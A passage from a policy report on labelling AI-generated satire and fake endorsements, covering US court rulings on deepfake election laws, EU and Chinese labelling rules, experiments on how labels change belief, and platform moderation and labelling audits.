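The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. California presented the label as an optional safe harbour for satirists, but Mendez treated it as compulsory because a satirist who left it out risked a lawsuit. He wrote that a "mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke." He also thought a label that large would drown out the message, and cited an earlier Ninth Circuit decision against a warning that took up 20% of an advertisement.

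Kohls objected to the state choosing the label's words and their size. He had labelled the video himself, so he plainly did not think every label would ruin it.

California made two good arguments in defence of the label. The first was that courts already accept disclosures in politics. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a requirement that political advertisements identify who is responsible for them, using a more lenient test than strict scrutiny. Mendez replied that satire is creative work and that campaign finance is a different setting. This reply has some merit, because a satire label interprets the speech instead of identifying the speaker as "paid for by" does.

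The second was that the court could strike the size requirement and keep the rest. In 2024 Mendez had seemed open to this. He wrote that a labelling rule might be constitutional if it were narrow enough, and he left in force a rule requiring audio recordings to include a spoken disclosure at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes. By 2025 he had changed his mind because, with the main prohibition gone, the surviving rule would have required satirists to label their work but not people who meant to deceive. A law requiring a small label on all deceptive election media would avoid that objection but would still face strict scrutiny.

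The final injunction protects only the named plaintiffs. AB 2839 therefore still applies to everyone else, though anyone sued under it could rely on Mendez's reasoning. California did not appeal the 2024 injunction. Alliance Defending Freedom's March 2026 brief in the AB 2655 appeal, *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), lists no related case in the Ninth Circuit, which suggests that California did not appeal the 2025 ruling on AB 2839 either.

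### Why AB 2655 fell under Section 230

AB 2655 applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. They had to give Californians a way to report deceptive election content, reply within 36 hours, and remove or label the content within 72 hours if it met the legal definition. Platforms had to remove it during the 120 days before an election. Outside that period but within six months of an election, they had to label it as manipulated and "not authentic". Candidates and officials could ask a court to enforce these duties.

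This law exempted satire and parody without requiring a label, so it avoided AB 2839's most obvious defect. But it defined neither term. A platform would have had three days to judge whether a post qualified, and good reason to remove doubtful ones.

Mendez did not need to decide whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment, because he found that Section 230 overrode the whole law. Section 230 protects services that host users' posts, and it overrides conflicting state laws. AB 2655 made platforms answerable for other people's videos. At a hearing on 5 August 2025, Mendez said that platforms "don't have anything to do with these videos", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. According to Alliance Defending Freedom, a legislative committee had warned that a Section 230 challenge was likely. Section 230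 could not settle the case against AB 2839, because Kohls was the speaker, not a service hosting somebody else's speech.

X and the video platform Rumble won on Section 230. The state then agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service, so Mendez did not rule on the satirists' claims. California appealed in September 2025 and asked the Ninth Circuit to reinstate the law. Cahill (2026), X's law firm, reported in March that outside groups had filed eleven briefs opposing it. If the Ninth Circuit disagreed with Mendez about Section 230, the courts would still have to decide the free-speech claims.

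### Minnesota and Hawaii

More than half of the states had passed laws on election deepfakes by January 2026, according to a count by the consumer group Public Citizen reported in The Washington Times (2026). Courts have ruled on few of these laws.

Minnesota's 2023 law makes it a crime to share a deepfake shortly before an election without the consent of the person shown, if the aim is to hurt a candidate or influence the result. The fake must be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it". The law has no satire exemption and no rule on labels. Because it protects any individual, it could cover a fake of a singer.

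Kohls also challenged this law, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's unlabelled post of the Harris video. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, ruled that Franson could sue but Kohls could not. Colloton (2026), in *Kohls v. Ellison*, wrote that Kohls's version was not a deepfake under the statute because viewers who saw the word "parody" would know not to take it as fact. The law therefore posed no threat to him. Franson could sue because a reasonable person might believe the same video without the label. But the court refused her an injunction because she had waited sixteen months to ask for one against a law she had voted for.

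The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Its reading of the law gives satirists a strong reason to use a label, although nobody in Minnesota has ordered them to. In a petition for rehearing, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that "parody" appeared in the video's title but not in the video itself, while the statute's test is only how realistic the video is. A title is easily lost, as Musk's repost shows. The court refused to rehear the case, which is now on hold for possible coordination with a separate challenge by X, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). In December 2025, the trial judge in X's case found that X had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*.

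Hawaii's Act 191 had no satire exemption but did not apply to media with a sufficiently large disclaimer. It covered false depictions of any individual in election advertising, a term it defined broadly enough to include an ordinary person's post. The state's lawyer conceded that the law could cover a private message to one person.

Dawn O'Brien, one of the people who challenged the law, wanted to post an AI image of Donald Trump endorsing Hawaii's Democratic governor, Josh Green. O'Brien opposes Green and meant the fabricated endorsement to lose him votes. She also planned a picture of Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". To use the safe harbour, she would have had to add a disclaimer in letters as large as those on the sign.

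The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) barred the state from enforcing Act 191. The judge agreed with Mendez that the disclaimer was compelled speech. She rejected Hawaii's argument that satire was safe because no reasonable person believes it, since people had mistaken Babylon Bee stories for news and O'Brien's images of Green would look real. Hawaii's own expert had accepted that teaching people to recognise deepfakes would help and objected mainly that it would cost more than a ban, but the judge replied that a state may not give up free speech to save money.

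Neither satire exemptions nor label conditions fully explain these results. The label conditions counted against the California and Hawaii laws, but both would probably have failed anyway because they restricted too much speech and the states had not ruled out less restrictive methods. The lack of an exemption made Hawaii's law broader and helped the satirists show that it threatened them. AB 2655 had the most generous exemption but was struck down for an unrelated reason, so it is uncertain whether a narrow law with an unconditional satire exemption would survive.

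### Why states can require more of advertisers

American courts give less protection to commercial speech, which is roughly speech that proposes a sale, than to other speech, and none to commercial speech that misleads. A state may ban the supplement photo, so requiring a disclosure in an advertisement restricts speech less than the state could.

The main case is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require lawyers to disclose such costs in their advertisements. A state can generally make advertisers disclose facts about what they sell if the facts are uncontroversial, the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception, and the disclosure is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. The Court reasoned that people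 value advertising mainly for its information, so an advertiser has little claim to withhold facts. Political speakers have a much stronger claim to control their message, and officials may be tempted to use a rule about political falsehoods against their critics.

Kohls's video was called a campaign ad, but it sold nothing, and California did not argue that it was commercial speech. The razor company's mock advertisement, posted with its logo, could count as commercial speech. Even then, there are limits on how large a required label can be. In his 2024 order, Mendez thought AB 2839's label would have failed even the more lenient test for commercial disclosures.

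New York's synthetic performer law, in force since June 2026, relies on this greater freedom to regulate advertising. Anyone who produces a commercial advertisement must conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer they know it contains. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. Advertisements for films, games and similar works are exempt if the performer appears in the same way in the work itself.

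However, the law defines a synthetic performer as one who is not recognisable as an identifiable real performer. An AI-generated pharmacist recommending the supplement would need a disclosure, but the fake picture of the actor would not. New York already requires the actor's written consent for this use instead, and a disclosure would not replace that consent.

New York also has a 2024 election rule that requires people to disclose the manipulation when they publish a political communication they know contains materially deceptive media. Satire and parody are exempt even without a label. This exemption avoids Mendez's main complaint about AB 2839, though a court could still object to applying the disclosure rule to other political speech.

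California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026, requires large AI providers to put provenance data in the images, video and audio their systems make and to offer users a visible label. Users decide whether to add that label, so the law does not require a joke to carry one.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 sets different duties for providers and deployers. A provider must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that software can detect that they are artificial. The marking must be as effective and robust as is technically feasible. This duty has no exception for satire, but a mark that viewers can't see doesn't interfere with the joke.

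A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system, except for personal, non-professional activity. Deployers must clearly disclose that a deepfake is artificially generated or manipulated, no later than when a viewer first sees it. The Act defines a deepfake as content made or altered by AI that resembles real people, objects, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". This duty applies to a professional comedian but not to someone amusing friends.

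The duty is lighter if the deepfake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work". The deployer must still disclose that the work contains a deepfake, but can do so without hampering the work's display or enjoyment. For a television sketch, the disclosure could appear in the credits or a brief notice instead of a banner across a politician's face.

The lighter duty works better for programmes than for single pictures. A realistic clip can look authentic by itself but belong to an evidently comic programme. A standalone image is usually the whole work, so its satire may not be evident if it looks authentic enough to be a deepfake. An image with an obvious joke may not be a deepfake at all. The lighter duty will therefore help mainly when a caption, a masthead or an absurd product shows that a realistic picture is a joke.

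The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Deployers' disclosure duties still began on 2 August as planned. For generators already on the market by that date, the amendment gave providers until 2 December to begin marking output under Article 50. The disclosure and marking duties both apply now.

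Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Its first draft, published in December 2025, kept the lighter treatment for satire and called for a disclosure that is visible at first exposure but does not intrude on the work. Regulators and courts will still have to decide difficult cases, such as whether a deadpan picture is "evidently" satirical.

### China's labelling rules

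China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require both a visible label and provenance data in the file. Under a mandatory technical standard, a text label on an image must indicate that AI generated the image, and its letters must be at least 5% as high as the image's shorter side, or 50 pixels on a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel image. Unlike California's minimum, this one does not depend on the size of other text in the image.

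A provider may supply an image without the visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must keep a record for at least six months. People who post AI-generated content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. Platforms must check files for provenance data and warn viewers about content that is, or may be, synthetic.

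The measures have no exception for satire. They are also easier to apply than Article 50, because they require a label whether or not the picture would fool anyone. But the label does not help viewers distinguish a political cartoon from a fake advertisement.

### What each specimen would need

The table assumes that a large provider's generator made each image. It covers only labelling duties, and a label would not make an otherwise unlawful image lawful.

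| Specimen | California | New York | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppet cartoon | Provenance data | None | Provenance data; no disclosure, because it does not look authentic | Visible label and provenance data |
| Supplement photo | Provenance data | None, because the actor is recognisable | Provenance data; the seller must disclose | Visible label and provenance data |
| Candidate photo | Provenance data; a political committee using it as an advertisement must also disclose | Disclosure if used in a political communication, unless it is satire | Provenance data; a campaign must disclose | Visible label and provenance data |
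| Mock advertisement | Provenance data | None, because the billionaire is recognisable | Provenance data; a professional must disclose, with the lighter duty if the satire is evident | Visible label and provenance data |

California's entry for the candidate photo comes from a separate law, AB 2355, which requires political committees to disclose when their advertisements are AI-generated. The law does not apply to a fan who posts the picture independently.

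The small "satire" mark on the candidate photo would probably not satisfy any of the visible disclosure rules, because they require a statement that the picture is AI-generated or manipulated, and a genuine photograph can also be satirical. In New York, the mark might support an argument that the picture is exempt, but a campaign would still have to explain what the picture ridicules.

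## Adding a label: whether it keeps viewers from being misled

In experiments, labels usually make people somewhat less likely to believe a fake, but a label can satisfy the law without changing what anybody believes. Platforms have also often failed to show labels on AI images, and the most common label, "AI-generated", gives no information about whether the person pictured endorsed anything.

### Three kinds of label

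A label can tell viewers how someone made an image, what the maker intended or what is false about it.

| Label | Did the scene happen? | Did the person approve? | Is it a joke? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | Probably not | No information | No information |
| "Satire" | Unclear, since a real photograph can be satirical | Probably not | Yes |
| "This singer did not endorse this candidate" | No information | No | No information |

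Viewers can't tell from an "AI-generated" label whether the person shown endorsed anything, because a synthetic picture can show a genuine endorsement. An actor might license their likeness to a supplement company, which then generates the advertisement instead of booking a studio. Conversely, Abercrombie used a real photograph of surfers who had endorsed nothing. A fan who saw the label on the candidate photo might therefore conclude that the singer had never posed in the shirt but had let the campaign make the picture.

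The label "satire" is more informative, because few people give permission to be ridiculed. But viewers still have to work out what the joke is. Conservative students found Stephen Colbert as funny as liberal students did, but were more likely to think he only pretended to be joking. An admirer of the billionaire could likewise enjoy the mock advertisement and still think the offer was real.

Only a label saying that the person hasn't endorsed the product directly addresses false endorsement. But whoever writes it has to know whether that's true, and a provider often doesn't. If a provider added it automatically to every picture of a celebrity with a product, some of the labels would be false, because some of those celebrities do endorse the product.

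### How much the wording matters

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested different label wordings on 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post containing a misleading AI image that had circulated online. Some saw the post without a label, and others saw it with a small banner under the image. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

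In the first experiment, with 3,223 participants, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). A "Manipulated" label, which described the media as "altered, manipulated, or fabricated", lowered it by 0.27, and a "False" label that mentioned independent fact-checkers lowered it by 0.23. The difference between "AI-Generated" and "False" could have been due to chance. In the second experiment, with 4,356 participants, a label that mentioned the use of AI and warned that the image "could mislead people" lowered belief the most, by 0.34.

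Suppose 40% of people would believe an unlabelled post, and their degrees of belief follow a bell curve. These numbers then mean that the "AI-Generated" label would reduce that share to about 35%, "Manipulated" to 30% and the combined label to 28%.

The "AI-Generated" label also had almost no effect on whether people said they would share or like the post. A person who stops believing a picture may therefore still pass it on, perhaps as a screenshot without the label.

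Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, found no advantage in using the harsher label "Misleading" instead of "AI-generated". In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six of them with AI images. One AI image showed the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring, a fabricated endorsement of a cause. The "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the images by 0.27 standard deviations, and "Misleading" reduced it by 0.28. However, the smaller text under "Misleading" also mentioned AI, so the labels were more alike than their headings suggest.

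The researchers asked whether the event in each picture had taken place, not whether Tyson supported the cause. A viewer could reasonably think that the event never happened but that Tyson supported the cause. Wittenberg and colleagues measured belief in each post's claim, so neither study shows how well a label corrects a mistaken impression of endorsement.

### Effects on true posts and unlabelled falsehoods

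Both of these studies found a larger effect than *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026), which tested a more realistic mixture of posts. In April 2025, 1,354 people in the United States and the EU each judged 24 posts. Half the posts had AI images and half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made a true claim. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-Generated" in the corner of every AI image, and the last saw labels that were wrong a third of the time.

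When an AI image accompanied a false claim, participants rejected the claim 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% if it did not. The effect may be this small partly because the instructions told participants to look for false claims. They were probably more suspicious than someone scrolling through a feed, so a label could prevent fewer mistakes.

The labels also made participants less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, such as a post about Lady Gaga joining the series *Wednesday*, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures. Overall, participants who saw the labels became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues concluded that people were using the label as a shortcut for judging the claim, although it concerned only the picture. Even so, about three quarters of those who saw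 the labels wanted them on real platforms.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found something similar in text. Their 4,976 American and British participants rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate, even when the headlines were true, though they did not think the label meant "false". But The Debrief reported an experiment, using science posts in the style of the Chinese platform Weibo, in which an AI label instead made misinformation more credible.

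For satire, the main worry is that a label may weaken a fair accusation. If the puppet cartoon has an accurate caption about the senator's votes, an "AI-generated" label could make readers doubt the caption. But the image experiments used realistic pictures, and readers may respond differently to a label on an obvious drawing.

Seeing labels on some pictures may also make people trust unlabelled ones more. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured this by labelling only half of the AI images. Seeing labels raised belief in the unlabelled pictures by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a fifth of the direct effect. The increase was clearer for real photographs (0.024), where it is welcome, than for unlabelled fakes (0.011), where it could have been chance. The result from Höltervennhoff and colleagues is more troubling because it involved false claims. If it applies to celebrities, satirists who label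 their work may make an unlabelled supplement advertisement look slightly more genuine.

### What remains after a clear warning

A small banner is easy to miss, and some participants in the study by Wittenberg and colleagues said they missed it at first. Clark and Lewandowsky showed their warnings before the video, with an explanation of what a deepfake is, and found much larger effects. In their second experiment, 86.5% of people who saw no warning concluded from the video that the official was guilty. This fell to 62.5% with a general reminder that deepfakes exist, and to 47.1% with a warning that the video itself had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". In the experiment with the vegan influencer, a specific warning lowered the figure from 87.5% to 56.0%.

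These effects are large but incomplete. When slot machine noise hid the official's confession, only 10.4% thought the video showed he was guilty. Compared with that group, hearing the fake confession raised the share by about 76 percentage points without a warning and 37 with one, so roughly half of its influence remained. The groups were small, with 34 to 48 people in each.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran a larger test with 1,250 people in Britain. In a video, a fake witness accused a fictional politician of causing a hit-and-run accident. The warning addressed both the technology and the claim, describing the video as a deepfake and its content as "likely to be false". It made viewers less likely to think the politician guilty, but they were still more likely to think so than people who had never seen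 the video. The word "likely" may have left some room for belief, although a platform that isn't certain the content is false would need a similar word.

Mistaken warnings can also mislead viewers. When Clark and Lewandowsky put the specific warning on a genuine video of the official, the share of people who relied on the video fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. A mistaken "did not endorse" label could similarly make viewers doubt a singer's real support for a candidate.

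An AI label may also do little to reduce persuasion that doesn't depend on a false belief. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some learned that AI had written it, others believed a human expert had, and others saw no label. The messages changed people's views, and the AI label did not reduce the effect. That is reasonable because AI authorship doesn't make an argument worse, whereas a celebrity's support should count only if it is real.

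### Labels that identify a joke

Kelly Garrett and Shannon Poulsen published the main experiments on humour labels in 2019. They showed people inaccurate political posts in the style of Facebook, each flagged as disputed by fact-checkers, disputed by other users, or from a publisher that described itself as a source of humour. In the first study, with 218 participants, only the humour flag reduced belief and willingness to share. It worked best on people already inclined to believe the story. A second study, with 610 participants, supported the main findings.

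Garrett suspected that the humour flag worked because it explained why the story was untrue. A fact-checker's flag contradicts a story without explaining why anyone would invent it. The humour flag also repeats the publisher's own description of itself, so a reader who distrusts fact-checkers has less reason to reject it.

This is good evidence for labelling satirical articles, but it applies less well to the candidate photo. Once readers learn that a bizarre news story comes from a humour site, they can usually dismiss the whole story. A "satire" mark on a picture of a singer in a campaign shirt doesn't make clear whether the joke is about the shirt, the candidate or the singer's fans. The experiments also predate the spread of image generators, and they didn't use AI images or ask about endorsement. Nobody seems to have repeated them with a realistic picture of a public figure.

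### Disclaimers in trademark disputes

Courts have considered labels about endorsement for much longer, because companies accused of confusing buyers often offer to add a disclaimer. In 1986 Jacob Jacoby, a consumer psychologist, and Robert Raskopf, a lawyer, reviewed the evidence and doubted that disclaimers help much. The next year a federal appeals court relied on their article in *Home Box Office v. Showtime*. Showtime had used HBO's name in a slogan and wanted to keep using it with a disclaimer. The court noted the finding that disclaimers built on short words such as "no" or "not" are generally ineffective, and required Showtime to show that its disclaimers would significantly reduce confusion.

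Jacoby often worked as an expert witness in such disputes, and the research concerned brands rather than faces. But the finding about "not" suggests that even the most accurate of the three labels could mislead, because someone who glances at "Not endorsed by" followed by a famous name may remember only the name and the product.

A disclaimer's position matters as well as its wording. *University of Georgia v. Laite* (1985) concerned a wholesaler who sold beer in cans with a bulldog resembling the university's mascot and the words "Not associated with the University of Georgia". The court found the words inconspicuous on a single can and practically invisible when the cans were in a six-pack. A social media feed can similarly hide a disclaimer by cropping the picture or shrinking it to a thumbnail.

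### C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks

A platform can label AI images automatically only if it can recognise them. OpenAI's images carry two signals for this purpose. The first is metadata in the C2PA format, named after the industry group that developed it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The generator attaches a record to the file, which can include the tool used and the history of edits, and signs it cryptographically so that software can detect changes to the record. Camera manufacturers and news organisations use the same format for real photographs, so a platform has to read the record, not just detect it.

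The second signal is SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind that is part of the image itself, unlike the metadata that accompanies it. OpenAI says a watermark can better survive changes such as screenshots, but metadata can provide more information. Neither is certain to last, and OpenAI acknowledges that there is "no single solution to provenance".

Neither signal helps a viewer until somebody checks for it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* introduced a public tool that looks for both signals in an uploaded image. The tool is designed only for content from OpenAI's own products. If it finds nothing, the image may be a real photograph, another company's AI image or an OpenAI image that has lost its signals. In August 2026, Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, looked for similar detectors at thirteen companies. It found detectors at six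 and fooled all but one of them.

### Audits of what platforms show

In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others. The Washington Post ran a test with one AI video the same year. According to a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database, no platform it tested kept the C2PA provenance data. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to click to read.

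A second audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, found some improvement in March 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the AI content posted there, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%.

The failures were partly due to incompatible formats. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, a commentary from the standards body for news media, explains that Instagram seems to read an older kind of metadata but not C2PA, while LinkedIn does the opposite. Pinterest reads both but could not interpret the version of C2PA that Google uses. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI. LinkedIn, but not Instagram, would therefore probably have labelled an untouched copy of the candidate photo from ChatGPT.

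AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates platforms, found that only about half of the synthetic images in TikTok's search results had a label, and that users' own disclosures were often buried among hashtags and descriptions. Even when a platform shows a label, people may not notice it.

Indicator ran both of its audits before the EU and California duties began in August 2026, so platforms may do better now, but screenshots will still lose the metadata.

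### Combining reach and effect

A label's overall effect depends on how many views it reaches as well as how well it works. Suppose that 40% of viewers would believe a fake without a label and 25% would believe it with one, but the label survives on only 30% of views. Average belief is then:

(0.30 × 25%) + (0.70 × 40%) = 7.5% + 28% = 35.5%

The label lowers belief by 15 percentage points among those who see it, but by only 4.5 points overall.

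The assumed effect is generous. On the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a fall from 40% to 25% is larger than the effect of any label that Wittenberg and colleagues tested. The assumed reach is close to the 33% in Indicator's first audit. Measured values give these results:

| Source of effect | Source of reach | Belief without label | Belief with label | Reach | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
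| Assumed | Assumed | 40% | 25% | 30% | 35.5% |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | Indicator, five platforms, 2025 | 17.9% | 15.1% | 33% | 17.0% |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | Indicator, Instagram, 2026 | 17.9% | 15.1% | 14% | 17.5% |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | Indicator, LinkedIn or Pinterest, 2026 | 17.9% | 15.1% | 67% | 16.0% |
| Clark and Lewandowsky, second experiment | Indicator, five platforms, 2025 | 86.5% | 47.1% | 33% | 73.6% |

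With the second row's values, if a million people saw a fake image, the label would reduce the number who believed it from about 179,000 to 170,000. That reduction is worth having if the label takes almost no effort to add, but it would not justify allowing a picture that a provider would otherwise refuse.

The table probably overstates the benefit. The auditors counted posts, not views, and the most widely seen copies of a picture are often reposts and screenshots. Participants in the experiments also had few distractions, and in two of the experiments researchers explained the label or warning in advance.

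The fall in average belief is the label's reach multiplied by its effect, so doubling either would double the benefit. Reach may be easier to improve. Raising it from 33% to nearly 100% would mainly require compatible formats and more durable labels, while no banner in these experiments had close to three times the effect of "AI-generated".

Labelling only a small share of fakes also increases the risk that labels make unlabelled fakes more believable. In the experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues, a label lowered belief in a fake by about 0.09 on the 0 to 1 scale, and seeing labels elsewhere raised belief in unlabelled fakes by about 0.01. If both figures held on a real platform, it would need to label about 11% of its fakes before labels reduced overall belief in them. With the slightly larger increase found for all unlabelled pictures, the threshold would be about 17%. Instagram's 14%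 is between the two. These estimates are rough because the increase for fakes may have been due to chance and would probably be smaller on a feed with few labels.

### Whether labels spoil satire

The Onion told the Supreme Court that a label at the top would ruin a parody, and Judge Mendez wrote that California's label would "kill the joke". Neither cited an experiment comparing how funny people found a satirical image with and without a label.

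The indirect evidence on whether a label spoils the joke is mixed. Participants in Garrett and Poulsen's first study found the humour flag more appealing than the other flags, but they were comparing warnings rather than rating jokes. In a 2011 experiment, Jonathan Leavitt and Nicholas Christenfeld found that people enjoyed short stories more when they knew the ending in advance, including stories with an ironic twist. Later research found the opposite. A deadpan picture may also depend more on surprise than a story does.

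Past examples suggest that many jokes still work when labeled. The *Hustler* page had a disclaimer at the bottom, Christopher Kohls put "PARODY" in his video's title, and regular readers of The Onion already know it is satire. A label is also unlikely to harm the puppet cartoon, because the joke doesn't depend on fooling anyone.

The complaint is much stronger for the mock advertisement, which is funny partly because it first looks like an ordinary one. A banner across the top would spoil that surprise. The comedian could put the label in small print under the slogan, where readers would find it after getting the joke, but it would also be easy to miss or crop out. For this picture, an absurd slogan is a better safeguard because it is part of the joke and people will want to keep it.

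A provider therefore has good reason to let satirists choose where a label goes, but not to accept that every label destroys satire. A mandatory banner of a fixed size would harm deadpan parody most, and viewers would hardly need it on an obvious cartoon.

### A label for the candidate photo

The best label for the candidate photo would be "FAKE ENDORSEMENT: AI-generated satire" instead of the small "satire" mark. The first two words identify what is false without relying on "not". The rest explains how and why the picture was made, and the research on combined labels and humour flags suggests this should help. If the picture doesn't ridicule anyone, the maker should leave out "satire", since the word would only be an excuse.

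If an image shows a singer wearing a candidate's campaign shirt, the label should be part of the image and run across the shirt, close to the candidate's name. It would then still appear in a screenshot, and anyone who cropped it out would probably lose the campaign message too. Someone scrolling quickly would see the label and the apparent endorsement together. The label would take little away from the picture, because a singer in an ordinary campaign shirt isn't very funny.

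Nobody has tested this wording, and the deepfake experiments suggest that some viewers would still think the singer leans towards the candidate. The label could also become wrong if the singer later endorsed the candidate. Someone who wanted to deceive voters could use another image editor to replace the label with plain cloth, leaving at most an invisible watermark that most people would never check. Even with the label, the singer would still appear in a stranger's campaign picture.

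## Acting after publication: complaints, removal and fraudulent advertisements

Once somebody posts a picture, the platform can see the whole post, which a provider usually cannot, so it can more easily tell a joke from a fake endorsement. Most large platforms have usable rules for doing this, especially in advertising, but their enforcement is much weaker. In one well-documented case, Facebook left up a fake celebrity endorsement that users had reported more than 50 times.

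### What a post adds to a picture

Suppose a comedian posts the mock advertisement in which the billionaire sells a solar-powered torch for use at midnight. Under this report's definitions, the picture is both satire and a fabricated endorsement. The rest of the post can make the joke clearer or obscure it, so that viewers see only the endorsement.

| Part of the post | Suggests a joke | Suggests a real offer |
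|---|---|---|
| Caption | "Now even dimmer" | "Half price until Sunday" |
| Account | A comedian known for such pictures | One named after the billionaire's company |
| Promotion | None | Somebody paid to show it to strangers |
| Link | None, or to the comedian's other work | A page that asks for card details |
| Replies | People adding their own jokes | People asking about delivery |

The link matters most, because viewers can lose money through it and a comedian has little reason to sell a product that doesn't exist. Paid promotion is weaker evidence, since comedians advertise too, but it shows the picture to people who have never seen the comedian's other jokes. Replies resemble the evidence of actual confusion that courts consider in false-endorsement cases, but they are easy to misread, because someone who writes "I'll take three" may have understood the joke.

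These details can also change after a moderator has approved the post. The comedian can edit the caption, and a stranger can copy the picture into a new post with a shop link.

### The platforms' rules

TikTok has the clearest rule on fabricated endorsements. Its guidelines that took effect in May 2024 banned AI content that falsely showed public figures "making an endorsement, or being endorsed", even with a label (TikTok, 2024). TikTok rewrote the guidelines in September 2025, and BusinessGhana's *TikTok’s new guidelines add subtle changes* noted a small change to the AI content TikTok permits. The new summary no longer mentions endorsements, but the detailed list below it, given in full in TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), bans misleading AI content that shows a public figure "supporting products" or taking political positions the person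 has not taken. The list also bans invented political endorsements.

The same text also allows "humor or art, such as a spoof, meme, or TikTok dance". TikTok still distinguishes false endorsements from artistic uses, but it doesn't explain how it treats a spoof that contains a false endorsement, as the mock advertisement does. The ban is best read as covering only content that misleads people, which would make an obvious spoof safe. That reading also protects the puppet cartoon, which a hasty moderator might otherwise remove under a neighbouring ban on misleading content that shows public figures "being degraded".

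TikTok revised its guidelines again in September 2026. According to a summary quoted in *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, TikTok still requires labels on realistic AI content and bans misleading uses. The changes described there concern regulated goods, so TikTok probably kept the list of AI examples.

Meta's main rule on fake endorsements, in its *Fraud, Scams, and Deceptive Practices* policy, bans using a famous person's image without permission "in an attempt to scam or defraud". This covers the supplement photo if the seller is dishonest, but not the candidate photo, because it sells nothing. Meta could still label the candidate photo, or refuse it as an advertisement, if it thought the picture was particularly likely to deceive the public about something important.

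A 2026 case exposed another gap in Meta's rules. Somebody altered a news interview with a young health campaigner so that she appeared to announce an official appointment and give diet advice while eating junk food. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains that the company left the video up because its bullying rule on manipulated images did not cover made-up conduct. In September the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, overturned this one.

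X relies more on identifying the account than on judging the picture. In January 2025 it introduced a label for parody accounts, which appears on their profiles and posts. Since April 2025 these accounts have also had to begin their names with a word such as "parody" or "fake", and they may not use the imitated person's profile picture. The label is useful if an account imitating the billionaire posts the mock advertisement, but it would not have helped much with the Swift collage, because @amuse was not pretending to be anybody.

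| Platform | Realistic AI posts | Advertisements | Parody and satire |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Users must label them; bans misleading endorsements even with a label | Bans misuse of a public figure's likeness without permission; takes no paid political advertising | Allows spoofs and memes; parody accounts must identify themselves in the display name |
| YouTube | Users must disclose them; the person shown can complain | Google's advertising rules ban false endorsements used to obtain money or information | Counts against removal |
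| Meta | Users must disclose realistic video and audio; bans attempts to defraud | Bans using a famous person's image with misleading tactics as bait | Allowed if the post mocks the element that breaks the rule |
| X | Bans deceptive media likely to cause harm | Bans deceptive advertising in general terms | Generally allowed unless it causes significant confusion; labels parody accounts |

Advertising rules are mostly stricter than posting rules. TikTok's advertiser policy *Misleading and false content* lists a public figure "making a false endorsement" as an example of banned content. TikTok also rejects or restricts advertisements with undisclosed AI content. The stricter rules are sensible because an advertiser chooses to buy an audience and can reasonably be expected to show permission first.

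### The Ronaldo decision

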